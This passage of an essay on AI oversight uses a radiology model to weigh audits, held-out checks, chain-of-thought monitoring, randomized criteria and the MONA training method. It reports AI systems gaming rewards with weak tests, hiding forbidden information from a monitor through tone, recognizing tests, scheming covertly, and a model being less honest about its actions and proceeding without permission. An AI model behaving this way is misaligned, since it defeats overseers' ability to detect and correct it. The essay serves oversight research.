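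Monitoring is difficult because AI agents can work faster and on a larger scale than people can follow. Kolt also repeats a point by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see a contradiction in asking people to monitor systems designed to outperform people. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways, and widespread trust in them would make any failure more harmful. Somebody must also act on what the monitors find.

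Enforcement includes dismissal, legal penalties and damage to reputation. A hospital can dismiss one of its ten radiologists and carry on, but if one model reads every scan, switching it off may stop the department. Damage to reputation doesn't directly deter a model, though Kolt mentions a suggestion by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that AI firms may be very sensitive to their own reputations and could train their systems accordingly.

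This argument relies on legal and economic reasoning rather than experiments, and it applies mainly to sanctions that work by deterrence. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that deterrence will work on a robot only if its algorithm includes the cost of the penalty. A lawsuit over a missed tumour could therefore influence the model only if the firm changed the model in response.

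### What an overseer can do with a model

AI also gives overseers some advantages that they lack with human professionals. Kolt points out that developers can make an AI agent keep detailed records of everything it does, and that they know its architecture and training data far better than anyone knows a doctor's mind. They can often read the intermediate reasoning it writes before acting. They can also run experiments that would be impossible with people. Kolt cites a study in which researchers built deceptive AI systems to test whether safety techniques would work on them.

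Repeated testing is especially useful with AI because a model can start afresh each time, whereas a radiologist who sees a test scan twice may remember it. If a model takes a shortcut at random on 1% of readings, and the overseer can recognise that shortcut in the test cases, 300 readings give a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

A model's errors are also easier to pool. Suppose 1% of missed tumours are later discovered. A radiologist who misses 100 tumours because of a blind spot will have about one known miss, which his colleagues may attribute to bad luck. A model that misses 10,000 because of the same blind spot will have about 100 known misses. Once someone collects them, the pattern should be obvious, and a single correction can reach every copy. Shared parameters therefore make a failure more widespread but also easier to trace, provided that some misses are discovered and compared.

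These advantages have limits. Kolt cites evidence that an AI system's written reasoning may not match how it reached its decision, and the reasoning may be too long for a user to follow. He says attempts to work out what a model's parameters do have focused on models much smaller than the commercial ones. Repeated tests also provide little information about a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

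The developer also benefits from being able to run a model many times easily, since that is how training finds shortcuts. The overseer can find a bad report in a thousand runs only by knowing what one looks like, while training requires only a score. The hospital may have even less access, since it cannot read the model's reasoning, examine its parameters or test a copy in private unless the firm allows it.

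## Which forms of oversight hold up better under optimization

The hospital and the model's vendor can still choose how to check the model's reports. Under the deterrence condition, a shortcut stops spreading once the expected penalty dP plus the intrinsic cost m exceeds the gain g. Most proposals for better oversight raise the probability of detection d or the penalty P, lower g, or slow the search. They don't raise m, so they give the model no reason to be careful where every check fails.

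### Rare, thorough audits

Suppose the hospital hires an outside expert to re-read a random sample of scans from scratch, and the firm trains the model on what she finds. Complaints already expose the hidden shortcut 1% of the time. If she re-reads a share a of all cases and finds the shortcut with probability q when it is there, the detection probability becomes

d = 0.01 + 0.99 a q

With g = 1 and m = 0, the penalty deters the shortcut only if d exceeds 1/P. She must therefore audit at least the following share of cases.

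| Chance that an audit finds the shortcut | P = 5 | P = 20 | P = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 38% | 8% | 2% |
| 10% | Impossible | 40% | 10% |

If each re-reading takes half an hour, raising the penalty from 5 to 50 saves a perfect auditor about 90 hours of work for every 1,000 scans. Malpractice law can use larger penalties to replace re-readings only to a limited extent, because a doctor has only so much to lose and few jurors would want to ruin him over one missed tumour, whereas a developer can make a negative score as large as he likes.

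The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* gives another reason to spend more on fewer checks. It argues that people could eventually understand almost any single action of the first very powerful AI systems, but would not have time to study every action. If larger models learn more from each judgment, developers might do best to collect far fewer judgments and spend much more on each, which the essay presents as a question for research. A commenter cites a paper in which larger models did learn more efficiently, though in a setting with several interacting agents. Slow audits can also make training less effective, because judgments arrive late.

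The table's figures are calculated as if the auditor's misses were random, but an auditor with a blind spot misses the same kind of shortcut every time. Suppose one hidden shortcut in a hundred is of a kind she never recognises. At P = 50 she can eliminate all the others by auditing slightly more than 1% of cases. The kind she misses still has a net gain of 0.5 and overtakes careful work after about 37 rounds.

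OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a system that fools its auditors to a stock trader who breaks the law but hides it well enough to look as lawful as an honest trader, and more effective. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to reason about a written rule against scheming before acting, and the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. OpenAI cautions that the true improvement could be smaller, because the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have distorted the results.

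Rare penalties also create a sampling problem. If the shortcut makes up 1% of cases, a batch of 1,000 outputs contains about ten examples. When d is 2%, there is an 82% chance that none of the ten is penalized, and in those rounds training strengthens the shortcut. A penalty of 50 at d = 2% and a penalty of 5 at d = 20% have the same average, but the variance of the penalty, d(1 − d)P², is 49 in the first case and 4 in the second. The developer needs larger batches or smaller steps to average out the noise. Capping extreme scores to keep training stable also limits the penalty.

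A radiologist doesn't have this problem to the same degree, because the prospect of an audit can be enough to make him careful.

An auditor can also examine the training process. By reading the scoring rules, an auditor might notice that reports on half-read scans score well, without having to find a missed tumour. The commentator thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to some training data and intermediate versions of models. They will assess, among other claims, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their published reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes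 the choice of assessors but considers the arrangement weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised.

### Held-out checks

A held-out check is a test whose results never train the system it tests. It adds nothing to dP, so it doesn't deter anything by itself. But training doesn't push the model towards passing it, so a pass remains informative.

A check that the people or systems being judged cannot influence can reveal problems that the measured score hides. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. The model earned credit for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write very simple tests and poor code that passed them, which earned a high reward. Better tests that the researchers had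 kept out of training showed that the code was bad. Patient surveys provided a similar check on English waiting-time targets, because hospital managers could not alter the answers.

The pressure returns if developers use the held-out check to choose among models. Suppose that of every ten versions the firm might train, one reads scans carefully, eight cut corners in a way the check catches, and one cuts corners in a way it misses. If the firm trains one version and gives up if it fails, it has a 10% chance of selling a careless model. If it keeps training new versions until one passes, it always has a model to sell, and that model has a 50% chance of being careless. The check still helps, since without it the chance would be 90%. But a customer who hears only that the model passed cannot tell how many versions failed first.

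Developers do respond to failed tests in this way, usually for good reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed but that staff noticed during limited internal use of a long-running model. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and improve the model, then restored limited access. Those failures are no longer independent evidence about the improved version. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on internal alignment tests. The model was less honest about what it had done and went ahead without users' permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. If the next version passes the same tests,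 that will be weaker evidence than if it had passed them the first time.

Published proposals for safety reviews that decide whether training may continue face the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Such a requirement gives the most protection if a failed review can end the run. If a failed review only leads to adjustments and another attempt, the developer is again searching for a version that passes.

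Developers can reduce this wear by using fresh test material. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing research agents on projects that people finished after the agents' training data ends, since the answers exist and the agents cannot have seen them. The hospital could do the same with scans from patients whose diagnoses were confirmed after the firm last trained the model. New scans do not help when the confirmed diagnoses themselves miss something, such as a tumour that nobody found.

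Besides holding back a test, a developer can hold back a source of evidence. The best current example is the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning, which reveals cheating more reliably if graders don't score it. OpenAI kept it out of the reward when training GPT-5.6, but it has not always managed to. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that the language models that scored transcripts could see the chain of thought in some of the training for recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the damage, but the episode shows that a held-out check can enter the reward by accident.

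Some evidence suggests that models have difficulty disguising their chain of thought. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a study in which researchers told models to follow a rule while reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. Most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, although they followed similar rules in their final answers 38% to 69% of the time. Reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers reduced this control by more than a factor of ten. However, the study tested only whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning, not whether the chain of thought would resist training aimed at disguising it.

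Chain-of-thought monitoring also fails if models stop reasoning in words. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) cites safety researchers who say GPT-6 Astra seems to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward would not prevent that. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now measures during training how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour, which should at least show whether monitoring is becoming less effective.

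### Undisclosed or varied criteria

An examiner who keeps the questions secret makes students study the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service tests in 1830, and Bevan and Hood proposed in 2004 that the health service make its assessments less predictable. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when unpredictable assessment helps.

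In one model, a worker divides his effort between two tasks and knows which one he finds easier, but his employer does not. She wants effort on both. If she announces fixed rates of pay for each task, she cannot get every type of worker to do both, even by offering a choice of contracts. She can instead commit to choosing at random, after he has done the work, which task will earn the higher rate. He can then insure himself against having worked mainly on the lower-paid task by balancing his efforts.

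Suppose she pays only for the task that the coin toss selects, at a rate β, and the harder task costs λ times as much effort as the easier one. If he works on both, the gap between his efforts is

gap = ln λ / (r β)

where r measures his aversion to risk. Let λ = 1.2 and β = 1. With r = 2, he puts about 64% as much effort into the harder task as into the easier one. With r = 0.5, he puts in only 10% as much, and below about 0.4 he ignores the harder task altogether. A worker who does not mind risk at all behaves as if she had simply announced the average rates. The employer also has to pay a worker who does mind risk for bearing it, so secrecy is worthwhile only if she values balance enough.

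The basic training update responds to average reward, so it resembles the worker who does not mind risk. Scoring a model on one of two criteria chosen by coin toss has the same average effect as scoring it on both at half weight. Secrecy does not last either, because each score carries some information about the criteria into training, even if nobody discloses them.

Ederer and colleagues note that a more complicated open contract could do better than a random one, but they set such contracts aside partly because workers would struggle to understand them. A model doesn't need to understand its reward, so a developer who can measure both tasks could set the reward to the lower of the two scores.

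Varying the criteria can still help by covering more failures. Suppose the hospital knows of ten shortcuts, each with a gain of 1, and can check each report for only one. If it always checks for the same one, the other nine have no chance of detection and no penalty can deter them. If it chooses at random, each shortcut has a 10% chance of detection, and a penalty above 10 deters all ten. Random checking works only for shortcuts the hospital already knows about.

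The case for secrecy is stronger with professionals because they plan ahead. Ederer and colleagues cite American law schools that gamed a well-known ranking whose formula was published. Some cut their full-time intake to raise its average test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. Vague legal standards, such as the duty to take reasonable care, may also discourage people from looking for loopholes. A surgeon cannot be certain in advance which lapses a court would excuse. An AI system that reasons about its graders might hesitate for the same reason, in which case unpredictability would help more than the average-reward calculation suggests.

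### Limits on optimization

Developers can also optimize less by taking smaller steps, stopping training earlier, or weakening the rewards for work that nobody can judge well. In the toy model, scaling every reward and penalty down by the same factor has the same effect as a smaller step size, so it only delays the hidden shortcut. The delay helps if the developer uses an audit or a held-out check to decide when to stop.

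A different kind of limit restricts what training can take into account. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action early in a task earns credit for every reward that follows. Leaving out the usual discount on later rewards, training at step i favours whatever increases

r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T

Under the method that Farquhar and colleagues call MONA, it favours whatever increases

r_i + A_i

where A_i is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the results, of how useful the action will be later. A model can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps that seem sensible to the overseer. For a shortcut that needs several steps, the early ones no longer earn a share of the eventual gain, so their g falls to zero unless the overseer likes them for other reasons.

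In the programming experiment, the model trained this way earned a lower measured reward but wrote code that did better on the held-out tests. In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from its own summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have done without using nationality, yet a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never penalised it. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but questioned the same figures when the researchers changed only her nationality to English. The model trained under MONA did about as well as possible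 without nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

The first model probably avoided mentioning nationality even before the monitor penalized it. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the sign of the penalty by accident, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the results hardly changed. The experiment shows that a monitor can report nothing wrong while the forbidden information decides the outcome, but it gives little evidence of how much the penalty contributed.

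The protection disappears if approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval on how well a second, fixed model decided after reading the summary, the first model again learned to convey nationality. They warn that a prediction market could fail similarly, because traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward, and so raise the approval without telling the overseer why.

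MONA also does not prevent shortcuts that take a single step. For example, a model could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. The hospital's model produces each report in one step, so MONA would not stop it from ignoring the edges of the scan. MONA would help more if the model also influenced later checks, for example by choosing which scans an expert re-reads.

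MONA's drawback is that the model learns only what its overseer can appreciate beforehand. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that expert players first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could produce such a move. If a model discovered that a texture no radiologist recognises predicts cancer, an overseer who approved only reasons he understood might train it to ignore the texture. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, and their evidence comes from two-step language tasks and a small grid game. They suggest it for cases where even rare disguised failures are intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to detect them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to using antibiotics, because it can favour the failures that survive.

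Malpractice law also judges conduct partly by whether competent colleagues would have approved of it, even when the patient does badly. Publishing the death rates of surgeons' patients rewarded results instead, which gave surgeons a reason to turn away the sickest patients. A surgeon whose colleagues judged each decision to operate on its merits would gain nothing by turning them away. Peer judgment has the same weakness as MONA, because colleagues can approve of a poor method that they all use.

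### A pass-or-fail floor instead of a quality score

If the hospital stops rating reports for quality and penalises only failures it can recognise, the hidden shortcut's gain g in the toy model falls from 1 to 0, because that gain came from the judges' preference for tidy reports. The expected penalty of 0.05 is then enough to make the shortcut rarer, though its share takes about 28 rounds to halve. Under the quality score, the same shortcut overtook careful work in ten rounds.

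That result depends on careful work never drawing a penalty. Suppose a careful model flags images that are too poor to judge, and administrators penalise this as a failure in one case in ten, while they penalise a confident guess in one case in a hundred. The expected penalty is then 0.5 for careful work and 0.05 for guessing. Guessing takes over after about 20 rounds, although nobody has rewarded a report for looking excellent. A floor can therefore still favour failures the judge cannot see over honest work that he mistakes for failure. Doctors are also tempted to leave doubts out of the record, but conscience and the fear of a colleague's testimony may hold them back.

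Economists have also found cut-offs fragile. Ederer and colleagues recall that James Mirrlees showed in 1974 how an employer could come close to the ideal outcome by paying one wage if measured performance clears a threshold and another if it doesn't. Holmström and Milgrom objected that the employer would need very precise knowledge of the worker's preferences, beliefs and methods, and that the scheme could perform badly if the employer were slightly wrong. Cut-offs also attract manipulation, as shown by the spike in the number of ambulance responses recorded at exactly eight minutes.

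A graded score is the better choice where someone can establish the truth, and a minimum standard is better where overseers can recognise only gross failure. A later result by Gabriel Carroll supports graded rewards in the first case. He considered an employer who knows only some of the worker's possible actions and wants the best worst-case guarantee, and he found that she should pay in proportion to output. His employer can measure the output she wants, but a hospital that cannot read scans would be paying in proportion to how good the reports look.

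The hospital could combine the two by scoring quality on scans with confirmed diagnoses and requiring only a minimum standard on the rest. Its model would then have a reason to do better than the minimum. In medicine, that reason comes largely from professional pride and reputation. This approach relies on careful habits carrying over from the scans with known answers to the others. Bowkis and colleagues, who discuss the same strategy for AI research agents, say its main difficulty is that overseers cannot measure how well the habits carry over unless they can already judge work on the harder cases.
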